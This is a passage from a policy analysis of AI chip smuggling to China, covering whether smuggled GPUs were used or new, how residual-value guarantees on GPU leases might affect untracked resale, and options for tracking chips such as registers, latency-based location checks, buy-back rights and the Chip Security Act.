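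Epoch values the chips in the Aperia and Li Ming cases at $250 million and $140 million. Both figures come to exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch presumably calculated the number of chips from the dollar values. The 2,400 chips in William's $120 million order were almost certainly new, because the order was large enough for Nvidia to send staff to check the installation.

Prices don't show whether the other brokers' chips were new or used. Mike and Leslie Zhou together sold about 6,800 chips for around $50,000 each, well above the manufacturer's price, but used H100s outside China were also priced at $50,000 when they were scarcest.

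Only three of the smaller cases consist entirely of A100s. Janford Realtor accounts for 400, the merchant for 60 and the student for six. Together they are equivalent to about 147 H100s, or 0.05% of the total in Epoch's list. By 2024 an A100 could easily have been used already, but dealers still had unsold stock, and Epoch does not record whether these chips were used or new.

Newer evidence is no clearer about whether the chips were used or new. In November, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, which would contain about 7,300 GPUs if each held eight. Epoch AI compared customs records in September and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Geopolitics of AI*). Some of the $3.2 billion gap may be the hardware that Malaysia is now investigating.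 The standard customs codes for servers do not separate new machines from used ones, so the gap does not show which were shipped.

### Used chips inside China

China clearly has a trade in used AI chips, but it is hard to tell whether the chips were first used before or after they arrived.

Repair shops offer the most direct evidence of use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mainly H100s and A100s, and that one of them repaired up to 500 a month. Some of the chips had been running around the clock for years. The owners were mostly Chinese users who could not go to Nvidia for help when their chips broke down, so the wear probably took place in China.

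An H100 in a Shenzhen workshop is good evidence of diversion, since US rules never allowed H100s to be sold to China without a license, but it could have arrived new in 2023. An A100 is weaker evidence of diversion, because Nvidia could sell A100s to most Chinese customers until the 2022 controls, and it sold them a slower version, the A800, until the October 2023 controls. A Shanghai company that bought A100s in 2021 can resell them to another Chinese company today without any chip having been exported illegally.

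The price evidence has the same problem. James reported that A100 servers cost up to $82,000 in China in June 2026, but this followed a crackdown on smuggling. If fewer new chips were getting through, buyers would have bid up the old ones already in the country, so A100 prices could have risen steeply even if no used A100s arrived from abroad.

The A100 servers on eBay were about $32,000 cheaper than those in China, which gives smugglers a reason to bring in used ones. But one B200 has about as much computing capacity as eight A100s, so smugglers who can get new B200s have little use for old A100s, though others might settle for them.

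C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, based on procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. Outside China, the average price of about $30,000 per chip would be high for a used A100 and ordinary for a new H100. But smuggled chips sell at a premium, so the price is weak evidence of whether these were used or new.

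The individual contracts don't show whether the chips were used or new either. C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026) lists four A100s that went to a state telecommunications institute through a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. They could have been smuggled stock, stock from before the controls, or chips that another Chinese company no longer wanted. They would support the argument about resale only if they had been smuggled after use abroad.

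C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. C4ADS does not report whether the chips had been used before they were shipped. An earlier investigation, AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), suggests that the supply was new on at least one route. It traced six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, and found that Vietnam's A100s came from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan.

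### Could used chips have escaped notice?

This evidence may be biased toward new chips because those are the ones investigators can look for. In the Megaspeed case, US officials asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the estimate of 50,000 missing chips comes from comparing imports with Nvidia's own inventory. Nvidia sent people to check William's installation because it knew about the order. These methods would not work for a used server that was resold without Nvidia's knowledge. A shipment of ten servers is also less likely to attract attention than one of several thousand.

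The objection is right about the bias, but the two C4ADS datasets and the AEOW/INPACT investigation show that outsiders can find shipments worth a few hundred thousand dollars, and even purchases of four chips. C4ADS believes its totals are far too low because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, but the size of the undercount is hard to know. Epoch's model uses a single detection rate for every kind of smuggling, which probably overstates how many small sales are detected.

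About 800,000 A100s would have to have been smuggled to match the computing capacity of the chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The A100-only cases in Epoch's list contain 466, so investigators and journalists would have found about one in 1,700. Such a low detection rate is hard to believe, particularly when many Chinese sellers have talked openly to reporters.

Used H100s are harder to rule out. The smaller cases in which the chips' condition is unknown involve about 10,300 H100-equivalents, mostly H100s. If all of these were used chips and investigators caught 10% of such sales, the bottom of Epoch's range, the total would be about 103,000 H100-equivalents, or 16% of Epoch's median for all smuggling. If investigators caught only 2%, the total would be more than 500,000. The 103,000 figure is already generous, because some of these chips were surely new, but the case records alone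 are not enough to rule out the higher figure.

Evidence from the Chinese side is less dependent on Nvidia's records. A hidden flow of used chips would still need buyers, and if it passed through the usual vendors, Epoch's second method should detect it. That method gives a higher median than the first, 700,000 against 530,000, but the ranges are so wide that the difference means little. A 2025 Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and was widely available, which is not what one would expect if the market were short of new hardware and relied on used chips from other countries.

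The data through 2025 therefore suggest that used chips probably did not supply most of the smuggled capacity, though it could have included tens of thousands of used A100s and H100s. The data don't show how many lawful resales came before an unlawful export. They also cover a period when few leased H100s had been returned to their owners. The two-year and three-year leases that began in 2023 and 2024 end between 2025 and 2027, as prosecutions and the new licensing rules are making new chips harder to divert.

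## Does a guarantee make untracked resale more likely?

The smuggling cases can't show whether guarantees will make untracked resale more likely, because Nvidia, traders and insurers began offering guarantees for AI chips only in 2026, and few guaranteed leases, if any, have ended. The best guides are what each party would gain at the end of a lease and how similar contracts have worked for cars, aircraft and other equipment.

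The worry about guarantees combines three claims:

1. Guarantees increase the number of leased chips that later come to sale.
2. They change which buyer a seller prefers.
3. They change what records exist.

One of these claims could be true even if the others are false. For example, a guarantee might lead to more chips being sold but also to better records of where they went.

### More leases, more sales?

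Guarantees can make leases possible that rules or cautious lenders would otherwise prevent. For example, *What is required if you rely on an estimated residual*, a rule for credit unions in the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies when a credit union relies on a residual above 25% of the equipment's cost. The credit union must get a manufacturer, insurer or other financially capable party to guarantee the excess. If it relied on a $90,000 residual for a $300,000 server, it would need a guarantee for the $15,000 above the $75,000 limit. Credit unions are unlikely to finance large AI clusters, but bigger lenders are wary too. Reuters reported in October that banks and investors value the chips lower than Nvidia does.

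Guarantees also lower rents. A cautious lessor might count on only $30,000 for a used server. If a guarantee let it count on $75,000, it could cut the rent from $8,811 a month to about $7,720 on the terms used earlier, saving the lessee about $39,000 over three years. The United States Tax Court's *R.V.I. Guar. Co. v. Comm'r* describes an insurer of cars, buildings and equipment that rarely charged more than $4 for each $100 of cover. At that rate, $75,000 of cover would cost $3,000. AI chips should cost more to insure, but even a premium five times as high, $15,000, would leave most of the saving.

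Insurance can also pressure a lessor to sell by a particular date. Clark, Healey and colleagues explain in *Use of Residual-Value Insurance to Support Debt Repayment in Leveraged Aircraft Leases* that an insured lessor can take out a loan that the rent does not fully repay. When the lease ends, the lessor has to sell the aircraft, re-lease and refinance it, or claim on the policy. A lessor that had already paid off its loan could wait for a better market.

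Car leasing is the nearest thing to a test of the first claim. In the 1990s, carmakers' finance companies assumed unrealistically high residual values to offer lower monthly payments. *Residual Value Risk and Insurance* (Goldberg and Hegde, 2009), a preliminary draft, cites an industry survey in which customers returned 44% of cars at the end of their leases in 1997 and 57% in 2002. Customers could usually buy the car for the residual value set at the start, so they were better off returning it if that value was too high. Work Truck, a trade magazine, describes carmakers inflating residuals again in the 2000s.

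The same could happen with GPUs. If a guarantee leads a lessor to set the purchase price at $90,000, a lessee that values the running server at $80,000 will return it, although it would have bought it for $60,000. The car figures are only suggestive, because used-car prices also fell sharply in those years and the carmakers were subsidising their own leases rather than buying insurance.

There are good reasons to doubt that guarantees will bring many more chips to sale. Pinsent Masons points out that leasing does not directly add new chips to the market, because Nvidia's output is limited however customers pay. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August. While they last, a lessor that buys more chips leaves fewer for other buyers, who would also have sold theirs eventually. A guarantee may therefore mainly make sales happen earlier, at the end of a three-year lease rather than whenever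 an owner would have replaced its chips. Sales would happen earlier still under leases that let customers swap old chips for new ones partway through, a right Pinsent Masons advises lessees to look for.

Many returned chips may also stay in the same building, since a server is usually worth more where it is already installed. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects lenders to insist on rights to step in and replace a failed operator, which would keep a cluster running in place. NVIDIA similarly tells investors that another customer, cloud company or operator can take over an installation. If guarantees raised the number of leased servers by half, but the share that lessors remove and sell fell by one-third, the number removed and sold would stay the same.

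Insurance need not prevent a renewal either. According to Clark and colleagues, an aircraft policy can allow for the lessee to extend the lease in return for an additional premium.

Some lessors buy residual value insurance mainly for its effect on their accounts. *Buying Residual Value Insurance*, a trade article, explains that cheap policies with little protection against loss let bank-owned lessors account for leases much like loans. In the United States Tax Court case, policies written purely for this purpose covered about $5 billion of the $16.1 billion of property insured at the end of 2006, but they made up less than a fifth of the claims the insurer had paid by 2013. A lessor that buys insurance for its accounts would probably have leased out the equipment without it.

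Documented evidence shows that guarantees and high residuals can encourage leasing, and that high residuals can encourage returns. The claim that more GPUs will leave their buildings as a result is still an inference.

### Two bids for one server

Suppose a lessor gets back a server with a promised value of $75,000. A cloud company that documents the server's location and intended use offers $60,000. A broker that refuses to say who will use it offers $110,000.

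| Arrangement | Lessor receives if the documented buyer wins | Lessor receives if the broker wins | Lessor's gain from choosing the broker | Guarantor's gain from choosing the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $60,000 | $110,000 | $50,000 | No guarantor |
| Shortfall cover | $75,000 | $110,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Index-settled cover, with the index at $65,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
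| Takeover guarantee, with a duty to deliver | $75,000 | $75,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |

Shortfall cover makes the broker's bid less attractive to the lessor, because the insurer adds $15,000 to the lower bid and nothing to the broker's. Index-settled cover doesn't affect the lessor's choice, since it collects the same $10,000 whichever buyer it picks. Under the takeover guarantee, the lessor must hand over the server for $75,000, and the guarantor then chooses between the bids.

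The two gains always add up to $50,000, the extra money the broker is offering. A guarantee can only divide that money between the lessor and the guarantor, or change who makes the choice.

Nvidia's proposed support could divide the broker's extra $50,000 between the lessor and Nvidia in two ways, depending on which account of the 25% is right. A floor of $75,000 would work like the shortfall cover in the table. But if Nvidia covered up to $75,000 of any shortfall below an expected value of $150,000, the lessor would end up with $135,000 by selling to the documented buyer and $150,000 by selling to the broker, including Nvidia's payment. The lessor would gain only $15,000 by choosing the broker, while Nvidia would save $35,000.

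Actual insurance contracts are more complicated than the table shows. Under the aircraft policies that Clark and colleagues describe, the insurer must consent to a sale below the insured value. If the lessor can get neither a high enough price nor the insurer's consent, it can make the insurer pay the full insured value and take the aircraft. The same clause in a GPU policy would make the documented sale harder to complete, because the lessor would need consent to accept the documented buyer's $60,000 but not the broker's $110,000.

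Insurers' usual defences against careless lessors can also make the broker more attractive. In the Tax Court case, the insurer typically covered slightly less than the expected residual, so that the lessor bore the first part of any loss. If a GPU insurer promised 90% of $75,000, or $67,500, the lessor's gain from choosing the broker would rise from $35,000 to $42,500. Aircraft insurers deduct the cost of fixing anything that doesn't meet the lease's return conditions. A $10,000 deduction from the original $75,000 cover would raise the gain to $45,000.

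Other terms make the broker less attractive. The Tax Court describes policies that pool many assets and pay only if their combined value falls short. Suppose a policy promises $150,000 for a pair of servers, and the lessor has already sold one for $30,000. The lessor ends up with $150,000 whether it sells the other for $60,000 or $110,000, so it gains nothing by choosing the broker.

An aircraft policy may also let the insurer look for buyers as the lease nears its end. Clark and colleagues warn that the insurer then has reason to offer the aircraft for no more than the insured value, because it keeps nothing above that amount. An insurer of the server would be satisfied with a documented buyer at $75,000, but the lessor would still prefer the broker at $110,000.

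Economists have studied moral hazard (the risk that people behave differently when someone else bears the cost) in leasing, but mostly in decisions other than the choice of buyer. Johnson and Waldman (2010) model how well drivers maintain their cars. Goldberg and Hegde show that lessors' inflated residuals would have caused huge losses for insurers, but leave moral hazard out of their formula for a fair premium. Any claim about how a guarantee affects a lessor's choice between a documented buyer and a secretive one therefore rests on arithmetic and contract terms, not direct evidence of how lessors behave.

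### Fines, lost cover and reputation

A broker may have an innocent reason to hide its customer, such as fear that the lessor will sell to the customer directly, but an innocent buyer would have less reason to pay 83% more than the other bid. Even in a domestic sale, the price and the secrecy together look like a warning sign that the lessor can't safely ignore.

The maximum civil fine for selling a single server is about $375,000. If the sale were illegal, a lessor that cared only about money would give up the extra $50,000 only if it expected at least a 13% chance of that fine. Shortfall cover reduces the gain to $35,000 and this threshold to about 9%. On a sale of 100 servers for $11 million, the maximum fine would be $22 million if officials treated the sale as one violation. The threshold would then be about 23% without cover, or 16% with it.

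Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators catch a quarter of all smuggling, which is above both figures. But detection does not always lead to a fine, let alone the largest one, and lessors may think they are less likely to be caught than the average smuggler. The threat of criminal charges could deter them more.

Losing the shortfall cover would not deter the lessor much in the example, because the broker's $110,000 is above the promised value and the cover would pay nothing on that sale. The threat of losing it is a stronger deterrent if one policy covers many servers. A lessor that had to sell another 99 servers for $60,000 each would be relying on its insurer for $1,485,000, and would be foolish to risk that for an extra $35,000.

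The contract determines whether an insurer could cancel the other cover. The conditions the Tax Court lists include paying the premium, owning the property, giving written notice of a claim and meeting the return conditions, but none concerns who buys the property afterwards. An insurer of AI chips would have good reason to add a condition that the lessor comply with export law.

A guarantor that takes over the servers has its reputation to consider. EPOKA, the Danish trader, promotes its more than 35 years in the second-hand market, and it could lose suppliers and customers over a smuggling case. A financing vehicle set up for a single purchase has less of a reputation to protect, although its investors may be well known.

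Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the guarantor is in financial trouble. Suppose it has promised $75,000 each for 1,000 servers that now sell for $60,000, and faces a loss of $15 million. If it could sell 300 of them to secretive buyers for $110,000 each, it would break even. The guarantor would be most tempted in a slump, when it would also be taking back the most servers.

### Records before and after a claim

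A guarantor wants to know what it is covering. EPOKA checks the hardware before and after installation, and has a contractual right to recover it. The IRS's *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (2011) examines residual value policies that required the holder to own the asset throughout the contract, and the insurer checked this before paying. (The memorandum concluded that such policies were not insurance for tax purposes. The Tax Court later held that similar ones were.)

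None of these documents specifies serial numbers. But without serial numbers, it would be hard to check who owned one server among a thousand identical ones, so insurers and lenders will probably demand them. They may also want to know who is using the equipment. Clark and colleagues note that an aircraft insurer may insist on approving the new airline if the lessor repossesses an aircraft and leases it out again, because poor maintenance lowers the aircraft's value. A GPU insurer with a similar clause would have a record of any replacement tenant during the period it covered.

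The way a policy measures the loss determines what the insurer learns about a sale. The policies in the IRS memorandum used the actual sale price, an appraisal or an industry index. To prove a sale price, the lessor would normally show an invoice, which should name the buyer. An appraisal records the server's condition and value but not where it goes next. With an index, the insurer needs no information about the sale.

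Even a policy based on the sale price may leave no record of the most worrying sales. A lessor that sells to the documented buyer for $60,000 makes a claim and sends the insurer an invoice. If it sells to the broker for $110,000, it has nothing to claim and no reason to send an invoice. The insurer's file would then end with the lessor as the last known owner. A pooled policy is better here because the insurer has to know the value of every server to work out whether the pool has fallen short.

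The insurer's interest also fades once it has paid. Under the contracts in the IRS memorandum, an insurer that paid received either title to the asset or the holder's legal rights connected with it. The IRS questioned what those rights would mean in practice if the asset had only lost market value, since there might be nobody to sue. An insurer that takes title will know whom it sells to, but not what that buyer does afterwards. Similarly, lenders want to know where their collateral is while a neocloud owes them money, but have little reason to follow the servers after it has repaid the loan.

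Guarantees therefore probably improve private records during a lease, and sometimes up to the second sale, but do little for later ones.

### Would Nvidia want the chips back?

Nvidia knows the chips better than any insurer, so it matters whether a guarantee would return them to Nvidia. *What You Need to Know About Vendor Guarantees* (Thacker, Rodrigues and Knudson, 2015) describes three promises a manufacturer can make: to buy equipment back, to help resell it ahead of new equipment, or to reimburse part of the lessor's losses. If Nvidia bought the chips back, it would own them again. If it helped resell them, it would probably learn who bought them. If it reimbursed losses, it might learn only how much money the lessor had lost.

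Accounting rules discourage buybacks. Thacker and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can't record a transaction as a sale if it keeps the right to buy the equipment back at a set price, under the revenue standard issued in 2014 and now in effect. The rules are more lenient if the lessor has the right to sell the equipment back, provided the guaranteed price doesn't give the lessor a strong reason to use that right. Nvidia wants to report its chip sales as revenue, so it has reason to pay for a loss in value without taking the chips back.

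Economic theory suggests a reason for Nvidia to want returned H100s anyway. Hendel and Lizzeri's *The Role of Leasing Under Adverse Selection* (2002) shows that a manufacturer with market power can profit from leasing because it controls what customers pay to keep a used product and can serve different groups of customers separately. If Nvidia controlled returned H100s, it could direct them to customers who would never pay for new chips and keep them away from those who would.

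Nvidia could also scrap the servers it takes back, so that buyers have to look for new ones. Suppose it destroys a server that would sell for $60,000. At its gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would need at least $80,000 in new sales to make up for the lost sale. The server's eight H100s have about the same computing capacity as three B200s, which cost roughly $200,000 as part of a new server. Scrapping would therefore be profitable only if at least four in ten would-be buyers of used servers bought the same capacity new. The required share would actually be higher, because Nvidia receives only part of a server's price.

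Destroying old chips seems unlikely to be worthwhile for Nvidia now. The company can't supply all the new chips customers want, so it would gain few sales, and it would undercut its argument to investors that old chips stay useful for years.

Nvidia's incentive to scrap used servers would be stronger in a glut. Nvidia raised its supply and capacity commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, and if demand fell short, it could have more new chips than it could sell. If the used server were then worth only $30,000, Nvidia would need $40,000 in extra sales to justify scrapping it. Scrapping used servers would also support resale prices by reducing supply, which would lower what Nvidia owed on its other guarantees.

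Nvidia has not said which course it would take. In its quarterly filing, it says only that it "may provide limited residual-value support" for part of some projects. While chips are scarce, its cheapest course is probably to pay any shortfall and let the lessor find a buyer. Nvidia might then never learn who bought the chips.

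## Ways to keep a record of resold chips

An airliner may have half a dozen owners over its life, and in the United States or Britain anyone can look up the current owner online. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI chips, though Congress may soon give the US Commerce Department the power to start one.

### How aircraft and cars stay on record

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft that flies between countries must be on exactly one country's register. The US register lists each aircraft's serial number, registration mark, and owner's name and address. After a sale, the buyer must apply for a new registration and the seller must return the old certificate. Owners comply because an unregistered aircraft can't legally fly and is hard to hide, since any airport inspector can read the mark on the outside of an aircraft.

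Lenders and lessors also use the International Registry, which opened in 2006 under a treaty called the Cape Town Convention. It lists financial claims on aircraft, such as loans and leases, and can also list sales. Registration is voluntary, but if two lenders claim the same aircraft, the one that registered first normally wins, so a bank that has lent $50 million against a jet has good reason to pay the small fee. The registry lists large engines separately because airlines swap them between aircraft. A record of AI chips would need to list GPUs separately from servers because GPUs can also be moved from one server to another.

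A car carries a 17-character identification number from the factory. US states issue a title, which names the owner and usually any lender, and a buyer needs the seller's signed title to get number plates. Many sellers also report the sale, because otherwise they may receive the next owner's parking fines. Scrapyards must report incoming cars to a national database.

A register doesn't always show who controls an asset. US law limits who may register an aircraft, so foreign owners often put theirs into a trust run by an American bank, and the register names the bank. A chip register would have to name users as well as legal owners, because many of the legal owners would be financing vehicles.

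GPUs have serial numbers, but an unregistered GPU runs as well as a registered one, and no routine check like a traffic stop would find it in a private building. The closest thing to a public record is the notice that a US lender files to record its claim on a borrower's chips. State offices index these notices by the borrower's name, the notices can describe the chips as vaguely as "all equipment", and most lapse after five years unless the lender renews them.

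Suppose a neocloud sells servers to a broker without its lender's permission, and the broker sells them to a university. The lender may still have a claim on the servers, but the university would find the notice of that claim only if it knew to search under the neocloud's name. A record organised by serial number would therefore help honest buyers, even if no government cared where the chips were.

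### What each measure would catch

A government could keep a register of chips or check their locations remotely. A manufacturer could reserve the right to buy its chips back, and lessors and insurers could write tracking duties into their contracts. The table assumes that owners cooperate and that researchers can see the results.

| How chips leave the tracked supply | Register | Location checks | Buy-back right | Lease and insurance terms |
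|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Only with inspections | Yes, if the chip is switched on | Rarely | While the contract lasts |
| Unrecorded transfer | Yes | Shows a move, but not the new owner | First resale only | Usually first resale only |
| Chip still counted under its old owner | Yes | Only if the chip moves | First resale only | Usually first resale only |
| Working chip counted as retired | Yes, if owners must prove they scrapped it | Yes, if the chip answers | No | While the contract lasts |

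### A register of chips

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify limits on training large AI models. Inspectors would keep a directory of who owned each chip and examine a sample of the chips for signs of forbidden training. CNAS (2023) proposed a register, backed by random inspections, to stop smuggling. It expected that smugglers could send thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year to China, and hoped enforcement could hold the number to tens or hundreds. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled to China was about 280,000 for 2025.

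A register could use the same incentives as car registration. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number at the first sale. At every later sale, the seller would name the buyer and stay responsible for the chip until the buyer confirmed receipt. An owner who scrapped a chip would need a recycler's certificate, because otherwise owners could sell chips secretly and report them as scrap.

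Inspections catch owners who lie, but resale makes inspections more expensive. Suppose one company owns 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. An inspector who asks to see 59 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing, and needs only one visit if the chips are kept in one building. Now suppose 100 companies own 100 chips each, and five of them have sent all their chips to China. The same number of chips is missing, but the inspector has to visit 45 companies for the same 95% chance of finding a missing chip.

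Small sellers would object to the paperwork. Edgevana's form, which collects most of the same details, should take a buyer about 15 minutes. That is reasonable for a $60,000 server but excessive for a $60 V100. Limiting the register to export-controlled chips would exclude the V100 but still cover the A100. Exempting small sales would be riskier, because a dishonest dealer could split a large order into many small ones.

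The millions of chips already sold are a bigger problem. Nvidia's sales records would often identify only the server maker that bought a chip. A government could instead require owners to register a chip before they next sell it. Chips that were never resold would stay off the register, but used chips would enter it at the second sale, when outsiders now tend to lose track of them. After a few years, a dealer offering an unregistered H100 would look suspicious.

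Companies might also not want competitors to know how much computing power they own. The government could keep the register confidential and publish only totals by country or type of owner. That would help researchers correct their world totals but not their estimates for individual companies.

### How a location check works

A location check depends on how quickly a chip answers a message. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

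maximum distance in km = 200 × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, since a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. A smuggler can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is but can't easily make it look closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, favours this method over GPS for that reason, though GPS is more precise.

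*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University, compares the method with the alternatives. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that only timed messages and physical inspections met all of their tests for reliability and security. The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. CSET still wants some inspections, because someone has to check in person when a chip appears to be in the wrong place.

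Estimates of the cost vary. In 2024, IAPS expected a software system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even a cost many times the IAPS figure would be small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro indictment, so the stronger objections concern what the method can detect.

One limit of location verification is its accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best, while experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology expected a few hundred miles from early versions. Both are accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but neither would reliably show a server moving from Singapore to the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, even though that move now generally needs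 a US licence.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little by itself, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is right, and it also applies to resale. If a neocloud sells a cluster and the buyer leaves it in place, every chip will report the same location as before. CSET's remedy amounts to adding a register, with one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, "even if the chip changes hands multiple times".

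### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off can't respond to timed messages. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these messages reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Used chips spend more time in transit and storage than new ones do, since they may pass through a refurbisher and two brokers before anyone plugs them in again.

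A chip's failure to respond can still be useful evidence of smuggling. Suppose a government monitors 100,000 exported chips, of which 5,000 are switched off for ordinary reasons and smugglers have taken another 500 and disconnected them from the landmarks. One in 11 of the unresponsive chips is smuggled, compared with one in 200 of all the chips. Investigators would still have to rule out ten legitimate chips for each smuggled one, and many of those ten would belong to refurbishers and dealers. A rule that let a seller declare a chip to be in storage, and set a date by which it should be running again, would reduce false alarms.

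### Nvidia's software

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It is free and estimates a GPU's location from server data and response times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. The company gave no start date and did not say which models the rule would cover, according to Voltgrid News.

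Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 3% of the three million Blackwells it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and the share is smaller now that more have shipped. The tool relies on signed messages that reportedly work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so the H100 servers now coming off their first leases are too old to use it.

The requirement also applies to neoclouds that want to buy from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition for cloud companies that want to become official partners. A company that buys used B200s from one of these neoclouds may not want new chips or partner status, so it could choose not to install the software. Nvidia might notice that the GPUs had stopped reporting and ask the neocloud where they went.

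### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of this law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in 2025, and it is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it on 3 December 2026. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December its leaders had not released the final text.

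*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version from June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. Instead of using timed messages, a company could arrange regular on-site audits or inventories. An American company that keeps control of its chips abroad, including their repair and disposal, could also certify that it still has them all.

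This flexibility would help with old chips. If a dealer shipped a used H100 from Germany to Poland, that would be a re-export, so the rule could apply even though the chip left the factory years earlier. The chip can't run Nvidia's tool, but the dealer could arrange an audit instead. However, audits are labour-intensive, and a small dealer would have fewer chips over which to spread the cost.

The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and "current end-user", and require sellers and distributors to supply the information. This is the closest any bill has come to a chip register. But Commerce would not have to keep the record, and Avellar describes BIS, the office that would run it, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, so a US lessor could still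 sell 100 servers to a US broker without telling anyone.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and in March called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, has since said Nvidia staff privately assured him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not put this in writing and has not confirmed it. Its decision to make overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for recent chips.

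Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips power. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The bill's June text is weaker, saying only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch. Even a real ban would not prevent an accidental flaw in the tracking software. A program that only signs a number and returns it should be easier to secure than one that also collects data about the server, which is a reason to keep the legal requirement narrow.

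Foreign customers may also dislike telling a US agency where their computing power is. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks. This might reassure some customers, though BIS would still receive the important reports.

### A right to buy chips back

Nvidia could also write a right of first refusal into its sales contracts. A customer that wanted to sell used servers would have to tell Nvidia the buyer's name and the price, and Nvidia could buy the servers itself at that price. Even if Nvidia never used this right, it would learn about each resale beforehand. This should also mostly avoid the accounting problem with fixed buy-back prices, because Nvidia would be matching another buyer's offer.

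Using the right could be expensive. In the earlier example with two bids for one server, Nvidia would have to pay $110,000 to keep the server from the secretive broker, $50,000 more than the documented buyer would pay. Other bidders might also stop making offers if they expected Nvidia to take the good deals. That would lower resale prices and therefore the residual values that Nvidia has offered to support.

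The right would also be hard to enforce after the first resale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, a 2017 case about refilled printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company can't use its patents to restrict an item after selling it. Nvidia could sue a customer that broke the contract, but usually not someone who later bought the chips in good faith. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro would have to put the same term in their own contracts.

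Nvidia's power over neoclouds comes mainly from the scarcity of new chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. That right is unrelated to resale, but it shows what neoclouds will accept to get new chips. A neocloud has good reason to keep its promises about used chips if it expects to order again next year, but not if it is going out of business, when it may be selling everything it has.

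### Leases, insurance and the Lloyd's consortium

Lessors and insurers can keep better records without a new law. Aircraft leases commonly require the airline to attach a plate naming the aircraft's owner, allow the lessor to inspect the aircraft, and restrict who else may operate it. A GPU lessor already needs inspection rights and limits on moving servers for export compliance, and the lease could add a list of serial numbers. For Blackwell chips, the lease could also require the lessee to run Fleet Intelligence and share the results, which would cost less than sending an inspector.

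An approved-buyer clause could extend the record to the next owner. The guarantor and lessor would agree in advance on what a buyer must disclose, and the lessor would lose its cover if it sold to anyone who refused. The clause should require the lessor to report every sale, including those at prices high enough that it has no claim. The lessor could also make the buyer promise to impose the same terms on the next buyer, but it would have little reason to check that the promise was kept.

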